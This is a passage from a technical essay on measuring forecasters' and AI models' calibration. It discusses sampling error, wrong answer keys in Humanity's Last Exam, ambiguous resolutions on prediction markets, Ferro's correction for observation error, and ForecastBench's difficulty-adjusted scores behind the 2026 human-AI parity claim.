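Suppose the informative forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. There is then a 50% chance that one of the five front-runners wins. After a single conclave, the share of front-runners who became Pope can only be 0% or 20%, never 10%, so this forecaster's ECE will be about 0.01 whoever wins. Over 100 similar conclaves, the ECE would fall to about 0.0008. Its entire ECE disadvantage comes from scoring only one event. The other forecaster's perfect score is also a product of the setup, because exactly one of the 100 cardinals has to win, so 1% always do.

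The difference in Brier scores is also partly due to luck. If an outsider had won, the informative forecaster would have scored 0.0104, worse than the 0.0099 of the forecaster who knew nothing. Averaged over both possibilities, the informative forecaster scores 0.0095, so its expected advantage is about 0.0004 per question, less than a third of the 0.0014 in the example.

With 100 unrelated events in place of one conclave, the number of Yes outcomes is no longer fixed. If the informative forecaster's probabilities are again right, the expected ECE is about 0.007 for the uninformative forecaster and 0.012 for the informative one. The informative forecaster's ECE is still higher because it splits its forecasts between two bins, each with its own sampling error. Adding more events brings both figures toward zero, which removes ECE's bias against the informative forecaster. Even with unlimited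 data, though, the two would have equal ECE, while the informative forecaster would correctly receive a better Brier score.

### Metaculus's 2026 bot tournaments

Metaculus's tournaments between professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots, show how little about 100 questions can settle when two forecasters are close. For each yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability of Yes}}{\text{professionals' probability of Yes}}.$$

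If the answer is No, the score uses the probabilities of No instead. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −1.25 means the bots' probability was about 1.2% lower.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
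| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

The *p*-value is the chance of a lead at least this large if the two teams were equally good. The spring figure counts leads for only one team. A two-sided test, like the one used for summer, counts leads for either team and would give about 0.49 for spring. The summer interval in the table is calculated from the *p*-value Wilson reports.

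In 2025, 93 questions were more than enough to detect the professionals' lead, which was over four times its standard error. The spring tournament had 99 questions by Metaculus's count, enough to show that the lead had shrunk but not whether any of it remained. If scores continued to vary as much from question to question as they did that spring, an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 1.25 points would require about 1,650 questions, and the same chance of detecting a lead of 0.26 points would require about 38,000.

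The summer result was the closest so far, but its standard error was about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. It is therefore not stronger evidence that the teams are equal, and the change between the two seasons could easily be chance (*p* = 0.784). Both results still make a lead as large as the one in 2025 very unlikely.

The spring result also depends on whether the teams are compared by average score or by the number of questions each won. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question and the questions were independent. The averages were nearly equal because the bots often won by larger margins. This is some evidence that the professionals were usually slightly better, even though the averages don't show which team was better.

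Metaculus avoids crediting the bot team with lucky forecasts by choosing its members on one set of questions and scoring them on another. For spring, it ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot that made the team by luck could not be expected to stay lucky on the 99 that the professionals answered. A ranking of individuals lacks this safeguard. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but Metaculus warns that the more forecasters there are in a table, the more likely it is that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

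These scores measure calibration and discrimination together. Testing the bots' calibration alone would be harder, because only 63 of the 99 spring questions had yes-or-no answers. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.13 on 63 questions, given ten equally filled bins and confidence near 80%. That is higher than the 0.120 that Claude Opus 4.5 got on KalshiBench.

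## Wrong answer keys and ambiguous resolutions

Adding questions reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the answer key. When a model answers correctly but the key is wrong, the evaluator records a mistake, and the more confident the model was, the worse its calibration looks. Forecasts have the same problem when a tournament or market resolves a question incorrectly, or when the question's wording allows two answers.

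### Why label errors look like overconfidence

Suppose an evaluator records a share ε of Yes-or-No outcomes the wrong way round, at random. An event with a true probability *p* can then enter the records as a Yes in two ways. Either it happened and the evaluator got it right, or it did not happen and the evaluator got it wrong. Together these have probability

$$p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon=p+\varepsilon(1-2p).$$

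If 5% of answers are flipped at random (ε = 0.05), events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 95% chance appear to happen 90.5% of the time, and those given a 5% chance appear to happen 9.5% of the time. Observed frequencies move toward 50%, so the forecaster seems too extreme at both ends of the scale. The expected Brier score rises by ε(1 − 2*p*)², where *p* is the forecast probability. This raises the score from 0.0475 to 0.088 for a 95% forecast but leaves it unchanged for a 50% forecast.

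Short-answer questions behave differently. If the key gives the wrong year for a battle, the evaluator marks the right year wrong, but a model that gives some other wrong year is unlikely to match the key by accident. Almost all the errors therefore go against the model, and a true probability *p* of being right appears as

$$p(1-\varepsilon).$$

Multiple-choice questions with *K* options fall in between. If wrong answers and wrong keys are spread evenly over the incorrect options, the apparent accuracy is *p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε/(*K* − 1), which reduces to the Yes-or-No formula when *K* is 2.

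| True probability | Yes/No, ε = 5% | Short answer, ε = 5% | Yes/No, ε = 18% | Short answer, ε = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 77% | 76% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 82% | 82% |

An evaluator can also use the formula to calculate what share of labels would have to be wrong to explain a result. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 events a probability above 90%, with an average of about 94%, and 14 of them happened. Wrong resolutions alone would explain this only if Kalshi had settled about 27% of such questions incorrectly, which is hard to believe of a regulated exchange.

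All of this assumes that label errors are unrelated to the model's answers. If the answer key and the model's answer reflect the same common false belief, the model's wrong answer is marked correct.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* had to write questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong answer key can easily meet that requirement. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Human review was not designed to catch them all, since the organizers did not require reviewers to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

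In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had experts and its own software examine the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers directly conflicted with published research. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the answer key lists oganesson. Only a few oganesson atoms have ever been made, all in laboratories. FutureHouse pointed out that published tables of Earth's noble gases omit it and that chemists expect it to be a solid.

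Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety then commissioned their own review. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset, and with 15.4% in the whole public set. The organizers compare this with the disagreement among physicians on complex cases. They add that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, which is close to how FutureHouse worked. Much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore comes from how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong.

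None of these error rates is high enough to explain the exam's largest calibration errors. Correcting the keys can raise a model's accuracy by at most the share of keys that are wrong. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the exam right, with confidence probably around 90%. Even if 18% of the keys were wrong and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its accuracy would be about 21%. Wrong keys could account for much more of the calibration error in stronger models.

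### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest repair effort, came from Alibaba in February 2026 and checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several leading models also attempted every question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. In-house reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they had positive grounds to think that it and its answer were sound. Only 668 questions passed unchanged.

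In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, models generated others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The answer key for one had placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye in the wrong part of the brainstem, and was corrected to the midbrain. The experts could not settle the remaining 689 questions, which are labeled uncertain. These judgments are not entirely stable, since Zhai and colleagues counted 641 questions as sound and 1,170 as repaired in the first version of the paper.

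The 1,143 questions include some where only the worked solution was faulty, which does not affect scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore measured the effect on models using text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed. Seven models answered the original and repaired versions, five times each. Calibration error is again the root-mean-square gap on a scale of 100.

| Model | Accuracy on repaired questions, before and after | Calibration error on repaired questions, before and after | Calibration error on all questions, before and after |
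|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 | 45 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 | 40 → 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 | 56 → 49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% → 48% | 79 → 44 | 66 → 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% → 48% | 70 → 39 | 55 → 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 | 56 → 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 | 73 → 63 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy on the repaired questions rose by 38 points and its calibration error fell by 35, so its confidence can hardly have changed, and nearly all the improvement came from the evaluator marking more answers right. Across the models, mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions whose wording had been faulty, and barely changed on the exam as a whole. Some of the bad questions had lowered the models' confidence, but by far less than they lowered their scores.

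GPT-5.2's calibration error on all the text questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* fell by only a fifth after the repairs. Some of the remaining error may come from the uncertain questions, which seem to have stayed in the full set.

### Could the repairs favor the models?

Models helped produce the new keys, which might have biased the keys toward answers that models tend to give. The paper describes model output as auxiliary evidence and leaves final decisions to experts. But its appendix contains a prompt that gives a model the original question, key and solution, along with earlier models' answers, and instructs it to find the correct answer. Another prompt is for choosing among three proposed repairs, and a third is for auditing the result. An expert who sees that several models gave the same answer may find it harder to reject, especially on a question at the edge of their field.

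The published scores give some reason to suspect that the answer keys for the repaired questions followed the models' shared answers, which would raise the models' scores and bring them closer together. The overall gains imply that about 26% of the text questions had changed, which makes it possible to calculate each model's accuracy on the rest. GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the unchanged questions right and 52% of the repaired ones, while Grok 4.1 got about 24% and 43%. All seven models did better on the repaired questions, where their scores ranged from 43% to 52%, compared with 24% to 48% on the unchanged ones.

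There are also innocent explanations. To get into the exam, a question with a correct key had to be too hard for the models, but one with a wrong key could be easy. Questions whose keys were later fixed should therefore be easier than those whose keys were always correct. The unchanged group also seems to include the uncertain questions, and wrong keys among those would lower the models' measured accuracy on that group.

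The bias would have to be very large to overturn the main result. If one repaired key in ten were wrong and matched an answer that every model gives, those errors would add 10 points to each model's accuracy on the repaired questions and less than 3 on the whole exam. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 on the whole exam. So the repairs probably do show that bad keys had inflated measured overconfidence, but the exact size of the improvement is less certain. A cleaner test would give a random sample of the repaired questions to experts who have seen neither the key nor any model's answer.

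Models can also add new flaws when they repair questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a test by Balepur and colleagues in which three models revised flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. These flaws were in wording and construction, and don't necessarily mean that the answers were wrong.

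### Checking only the questions that models fail

Expert time is expensive, so auditors often look only at questions where a model disagrees with the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues at Yale took 202 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and selected the 98 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Physicists examined all 98, each working in their own subfield. They blamed the question or key in 86 cases, the grading in 4 and the model in 8. At least 86 of the 202 questions (43%) were therefore faulty, a far higher rate than the organizers found for the exam as a whole. The physicists counted a question as faulty if it left out an assumption needed to determine the answer.

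After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. This increase is weak evidence that the questions were faulty, because deleting any 86 questions that a model always fails would raise a score of 47% to 82%. The experts' verdicts on the 98 questions are better evidence, but nobody checked the 104 questions that the model had answered correctly at least once.

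Checking only the questions a model got wrong can make a calibrated model look underconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 80 clear questions and gets 64 right. It states 50% on 20 ambiguous questions, because the wording doesn't settle which reading the answer key uses, and matches the key on 10. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 74%. An auditor who examines only the wrong answers removes 10 ambiguous questions and leaves the 10 the model got right. Accuracy on the remaining 90 questions is 82%, while mean confidence is 77%. Removing all 20 ambiguous questions would have left both at 80%.

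Benchmark makers commonly use models' answers to decide which answer keys to review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, reviewed its multiple-choice keys only where at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. This review would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* is a set of research-level questions that mathematicians wrote at a workshop. According to the organizers' 2026 account, many contributors revised questions, and sometimes answers, after reading the models' replies. All the contributors could see every question and answer, but the last round of review covered only questions that no model had solved.

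Graders, like wrong keys, can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. On PHYBench, another physics benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the key had √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. Across six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues attributed 194 of 308 apparent failures to the questions or keys, 95 to grading and 19 to the model.

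The auditors did not measure calibration, but their corrections would affect calibration scores. A model that stated 80% confidence on each of those physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* would have looked overconfident by 33 points before the audit and by 1 point after it. Because the auditors looked only at failures, its true overconfidence could lie between those figures.

### How forecasters word and settle questions

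The answer to a forecasting question does not exist yet when the question is written, so the writer has to say what will count as a Yes. Decision analysts check this wording with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly, but could not ask what the writer meant, could answer it without making a judgment call. "Will the war end this summer?" fails because the clairvoyant might see a truce with occasional shelling and have to decide whether the war had ended. "Will both governments announce a ceasefire by August 31, according to Reuters?" comes much closer to passing.

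Tournament questions usually specify the source that will decide the outcome, an exact deadline and time zone, and rules for unusual cases, such as the source revising its figures. If a question turns out to have no valid answer, the organizers annul it and nobody gets a score for it.

A question may name a source that does not provide the data needed to resolve it. This happened with all three invalid questions in a hand-checked sample of 100 from Bosse and colleagues. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. For the other two, the named source did not publish the required figure.

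Prediction markets cannot annul a question so easily, because traders have money on it. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, others can dispute it by putting up a deposit, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote if the dispute continues. In 2025, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In June he wore a dark jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. Traders agreed on what he had worn but disagreed about whether it counted as a suit, and the market resolved No.

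The 2024 presidential election in Venezuela produced a more serious dispute. The electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, while tallies collected by the opposition showed a large victory for Edmundo González. Polymarket's rules named official information as the main source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting, and the voters who settled the market chose González. Forecasters who had correctly predicted how people would vote therefore won their bets against those who had correctly predicted that the authorities would declare Maduro the winner.

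### Error rates of automated resolvers

Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken over 300 hours. The team used AI agents instead. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled on each question, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 joined in on the 131 questions where the three disagreed.

The system made four errors in 100 questions when checked against the expert's rulings. It wrongly resolved one question as Yes and another as No, and it gave answers to two that should have been annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The system annulled only five questions in all. At the expert's rate of three in 100, it would have annulled about 45. On their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled none. They tended to accept snippets from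 search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

The Yes-or-No formula applies only to the two reversed answers. With 2% of outcomes reversed, a calibrated forecaster with a true Brier score of 0.124 would get 0.134, and one with a true score of 0.173 would get 0.179. The errors raise the better forecaster's score more, which narrows the gap between the two by 8%, too little to change most rankings.

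An error shared by the forecaster and the resolver could matter more. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score in this test, and agents based on the same model had decided most of the outcomes. If it misread a question the same way in both roles, it got credit for a wrong forecast. With about two reversed answers per 100 questions, this is unlikely to account for its lead of 0.015 over GPT-5, since GPT-5 would have had to be confidently right on nearly all of them. The risk of shared errors is still a good reason to have a different model or a person resolve the questions.

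*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a thesis that tests AI resolvers on KalshiBench questions, argues that resolving is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting, because the event is already over and the resolver needs evidence more than good probabilities. This is true of most questions, but more evidence about the event does not help with disputes like the one about the suit. In those cases, a resolver that reports 60% confidence in its ruling gives an evaluator more information than one that only answers No.

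### Predicting the event or the ruling

A scoring rule uses the recorded outcome, so it rewards a forecaster for predicting the resolver's ruling rather than the event itself. If the resolver reverses 5% of outcomes and an event has a 95% chance of happening, a forecast of 90.5% gets the best expected score. Label errors therefore reward a forecaster for capping its probabilities. Even for an event that is certain, stating 95% gives a better expected Brier score than stating 100% (0.0475 against 0.05). The incentive is stronger with the logarithmic score. If 1% of rulings are wrong, stating 99.9% for a certain event gives an expected loss of 0.070, while stating 99% gives 0.056.

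A trader on Polymarket should predict the ruling, because the ruling decides who gets paid. But a hospital that wants to know whether a drug shipment will arrive needs a forecast of the arrival itself, with no allowance for the chance that a website will later misreport it. A model tuned on noisy labels may learn never to give a probability above 95%, and its users then cannot tell a risk of one in twenty from one in a thousand. On short-answer questions with 18% wrong keys, a model does best by multiplying every confidence by 0.82. It would then look calibrated on the benchmark but be underconfident by up to 18 points everywhere else.

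Unlike a clerical error, ambiguity is part of the question, so a forecast should reflect it. Whether Zelenskyy will wear a suit, for example, depends partly on what counts as a suit. It is probably best to ask for two probabilities, one that the event happens under a stated definition and another that the resolver will say Yes. Scoring both would show whether a forecaster misjudged the event or how the question would be resolved.

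### What happens when ambiguous questions are dropped

The chance that a question is annulled often depends on what happened, so annulment may not be neutral even though nobody gains or loses points. For example, if no ceasefire is ever announced, the answer to a ceasefire question is plainly No, but if the two sides announce one and then keep shooting, people argue about the answer and the question is more likely to be annulled.

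Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% probability to each of 200 events, and 60 of them happen. The organizers annul 12 of those 60 questions because the event happened in a disputed form, and 4 of the 140 questions whose events did not happen. That leaves 48 Yes outcomes among 184 questions, or 26%, so the forecasts look 4 points too high. As with a failure filter, the odds of Yes are multiplied by the ratio of the survival rates for Yes and No questions, here 0.80 to 0.97.

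Removing ambiguous questions before the outcomes are known avoids this bias, but it narrows the range of questions tested. Bosse and colleagues kept a question only if AI reviewers gave it the top rating for both quality and clarity and were very certain that an agent could resolve it. Calibration on the remaining questions is weak evidence of calibration on the vague questions that people actually ask, such as whether a company is "in trouble". Organizers can at least publish the forecasts on annulled questions and report how the results would change if those questions had all resolved Yes or all resolved No.

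### How meteorologists correct for observation error

Weather records also contain errors, because instruments and observers can miss events. A tornado that crosses empty farmland, for example, may go unseen. If observers miss 20% of tornadoes, events with a correct 10% forecast will appear to happen 8% of the time. If better reporting later means that only 5% are missed, the apparent frequency rises to 9.5%, and the forecasts seem to have improved even though they haven't changed.

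Ferro, who had earlier helped to develop the small-sample correction described in the previous section, addressed this in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (2017). Proper scores computed from imperfect observations favor whoever best predicts the observations, and this can be a worse forecaster of the truth. Ferro's solution is to adjust the penalties so that, averaged over the observation errors, they equal the penalties the forecaster would have received if everyone knew the truth. Suppose observers report a share *a* of non-events as events and miss a share *b* of real events. For the Brier score, the corrected penalty after a recorded Yes is

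$$\frac{(1-a)(1-p)^2-b\,p^2}{1-a-b},$$

and after a recorded No it is

$$\frac{(1-b)\,p^2-a(1-p)^2}{1-a-b}.$$

For a correct forecast of 95%, with *a* and *b* both 0.05, the corrected penalty is −0.0475 if the recorded answer is Yes and 0.9525 if it is No. The negative penalty compensates for the times when the record is wrong. The recorded answer is Yes 90.5% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.0475, the same as it would be if the record had no errors. The correction also removes the incentive to cap probabilities, because a forecast of 100% for a certain event now has an average penalty of zero. However, the corrected penalties are noisier, since the gap between them has grown from 0.9 to 1.

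The same correction works for short-answer benchmarks, where *a* is close to zero and *b* is the share of wrong keys. To correct accuracy, just divide it by 1 − *b*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the text questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Correcting for the organizers' overall rate of 15.4% wrong keys raises that to 39%. Zhai and colleagues measured 43% after their repairs.

Ferro's method needs reliable error rates, and benchmarks rarely have them. Finding two reversed answers in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Well-calibrated 95% forecasts would appear to be right 94.8% of the time at the lower rate and 88.7% at the higher one. The error rate may also differ between subjects, as it seems to between physics and the rest of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Using a single average rate would then correct too much for some questions and too little for others.

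Wrong labels distort measured calibration most among confident answers, so an evaluator with limited expert time could check those first. If a model gave 400 answers with at least 95% confidence and the key marks 40 of them wrong, experts could check all 40 and a random 60 of the 360 marked right. Each labeling error found among the 60 then counts as six, because the experts checked only one in six of the answers marked right. The experts should work out their own answers before they see the key or the model's reply.

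## Comparing and transferring results across question sets

Even when every answer key is right, two forecasters' scores may not be comparable if they answered different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compares BLF, a forecasting system that searches the web, with xAI's Grok 4.20 on ForecastBench questions. The scores use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. BLF got 73.3 and Grok 70.5, but Grok had answered only the first of two rounds of questions. On that round BLF got 71.9, so half of its 2.8-point lead came from the second round being easier. Chance could easily explain the remaining 1.4 points.

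The questions usually affect scores far more than the forecaster does. Kevin Murphy broke down the variation in scores across 12 forecasting methods and 400 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of it and differences between methods for 2.7%. The rest came from randomness between runs and from methods doing better on some questions than on others. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven models and reports 85.2% for questions and 0.5% for models. The forecaster's share would be larger if some of the forecasters were very bad.

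### Comparing entrants who answered different questions

The safest comparison uses only the questions that both forecasters answered, but sometimes there are none. For example, superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 have no questions in common.

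Some organizers fill in missing forecasts. ForecastBench requires models to answer 95% of the questions and enters 50% for the rest. This is a heavy penalty when the answer is obvious, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, while almost any real forecast would have scored close to zero. The competition described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) used a milder rule. People who joined a question late got the median score of the other forecasters for the days they had missed, which made latecomers look average. Calibration measurements should exclude filled-in forecasts, because the forecaster never stated them.

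Many tournaments score forecasters relative to each other. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that people who choose their own questions can improve their Brier scores by picking easy ones. It corrects for this by subtracting the mean Brier score of everyone who answered a question and dividing by the standard deviation. But when everyone nearly agrees on a question, the standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it makes a trivial difference count as a large one. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) only subtracts, comparing each forecast with the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by other people. This also allows for how much anyone could have known at the time. Metaculus's peer score uses the same formula as its bot tournaments, but with the geometric mean of everyone else's probabilities in place of the professionals' probability.

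All of these scores depend on who else took part. An average forecaster looks good on questions that attracted weak forecasters and bad on those that attracted experts. A market price is a steadier reference when one is available.

### ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and publishes 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data, such as whether a stock will close higher in a month than it does today. ForecastBench first ranked entrants by ordinary Brier score. Once entrants no longer answered the same questions, it switched to

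$$\text{adjusted score}_i=\mathrm{BS}_i-\gamma_i+\bar\gamma,$$

where γ<sub>i</sub> is the difficulty of question *i* and γ̄ is the average difficulty of all questions. For a market question, γ<sub>i</sub> is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The table shows a pool of four market questions, two answered by each forecaster.

| Question | Market price | Outcome | Difficulty | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast |
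|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | 0.01 | 15% | none |
| 2 | 10% | No | 0.01 | 15% | none |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | none | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | No | 0.36 | none | 50% |

Ann's Brier score is 0.0225 and Ben's is 0.25. The average difficulty is 0.185. Ann's adjusted score is 0.0225 − 0.01 + 0.185 = 0.1975, and Ben's is 0.25 − 0.36 + 0.185 = 0.075. Ben now ranks well ahead because he did much better than the market, while Ann did slightly worse.

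But Ben just said 50% both times, and the adjustment rewards him because the market favored the wrong outcome on both questions. Over many questions, this luck averages out. If events priced at 40% happen 40% of the time, the market's expected score is 0.24, while always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is slightly worse. The adjustment then works as intended, even between a set of coin tosses and a set of easy questions, because a forecaster who says 50% on a coin toss does as well as the market.

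Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the entrants' own scores. It assumes that each score is the sum of an entrant effect and a question effect. Suppose model X scores 0.10 on one question and 0.20 on another, so the second seems harder by 0.10. Model Y answered only the first and scored 0.12, while model Z answered only the second and scored 0.18. Y was 0.02 worse than X and Z was 0.02 better, so Z is estimated to be 0.04 better than Y, although its raw score is 0.06 worse. With real data, a least-squares fit does this for thousands of scores at once. Any two entrants can be compared if a chain of shared questions connects them, which is how ForecastBench can rank GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters together.

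The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.91 for the adjusted score, 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

### What the adjustment assumes

Adding and subtracting difficulty is fair only if an entrant's advantage is the same on easy and hard questions. In the chain above, if X were weak on the second question's subject, the fit would attribute that weakness to the question's difficulty and rate Z too highly. Dominus tested this assumption on 423,396 published forecasts for market questions. When the market's Brier score rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only 0.067. An entrant given harder questions would therefore look better than it should.

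The market price also has to be an equally good reference everywhere. Tournament entrants see a price that is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due, while the adjustment uses the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer price 0.0767, so an entrant who copies the price it saw scores slightly worse than the market.

Brier Index figures from different dates are not comparable, even for the same forecasts. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made those forecasts in 2024 and still beat the market by the same 0.0173. The index fell because γ̄ rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as newer questions resolved. Subtracting 0.0173 from each value of γ̄ and converting to the index gives 80.3 and 75.6. Someone who compared the humans' April figure with a model's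 August figure would see a human lead that comes mostly from the change in γ̄.

### Item response theory

Students who sit different versions of an exam pose the same problem. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test taker together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *z* correctly with probability

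$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}.$$

Under the Rasch model, an AI model that gets 73% of questions of difficulty 0 right has an ability of about 1. Another that gets 50% right on questions of difficulty 2 has an ability of 2, so it is the better model despite its lower accuracy. The Rasch model does not assume that an advantage in ability raises accuracy equally on all questions. One extra unit of ability adds 23 percentage points on a question that a model has a 50% chance of getting right, but only 3 points on a question that it already gets right 95% of the time.

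Estimating question difficulty takes a lot of data, because the question sets must share test takers and many test takers must answer each question. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets, leaving out questions with fewer than 30 test takers. More elaborate versions, which also estimate how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, did no better, probably because there were too few models. For questions nobody has answered, Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict difficulty from the question's text.

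For calibration, this is mainly useful as a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model under test. An evaluator can estimate difficulty from other models' answers, sort the questions by it, and see how overconfidence changes from easy to hard. Lucky or unlucky answers by the tested model then can't create a hard-easy effect.

Applying the theory to probability forecasts is harder. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed a geopolitical forecasting tournament with a model in which a question's difficulty also changes with the time left until it resolves. They estimated each person's ability from ten forecasts and again from 66 others. The two estimates correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.59 for standardized Brier scores and 0.48 for plain ones. The ability estimate was therefore more stable, but the test compared each measure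 only with itself, so it doesn't show that the ability estimate predicts future Brier scores better than past Brier scores do.

The method assumes that whether a forecast is missing is unrelated to how good it would have been, but people who choose their questions probably skip the ones they find hard. Merkle and colleagues thought the full data would break this assumption, so they used only 241 of the 1,593 participants, all of whom had answered nearly every question. They therefore avoided the situation where an adjustment is most needed. Their model also gives only a light penalty for confident mistakes and favors risk-taking, so it is a poor tool for finding overconfidence.

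### The July 2026 parity result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided *p*-value of 0.41 on a test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Systems from xAI had values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of parity than showing that there is none, so the institute was right to include the word "likely".

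The result depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment, because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave forecasts once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on these and the market scored 0.100, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. Its advantage over the market was therefore 0.0047 larger than the humans', but given the published error margins, the true gap could be anything from 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 in the humans' favor.

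The human questions were about 0.023 harder than average for the market. If superforecasters gained from hard questions as much as the average forecaster did, the adjustment would make them look better by about 0.008, which is more than the gap. Dominus then ran a second check, which sorted questions by how close the market price was to 50% and included only strong forecasters. It found that the mix of questions had worsened the superforecasters' score by a negligible 0.0006. I trust the second check more because a price is known in advance. A market's Brier score is high mainly when the outcome was a surprise, and almost any cautious forecast looks good in those cases. So the adjustment probably did not create the parity result. The small number of human market questions is a bigger problem.

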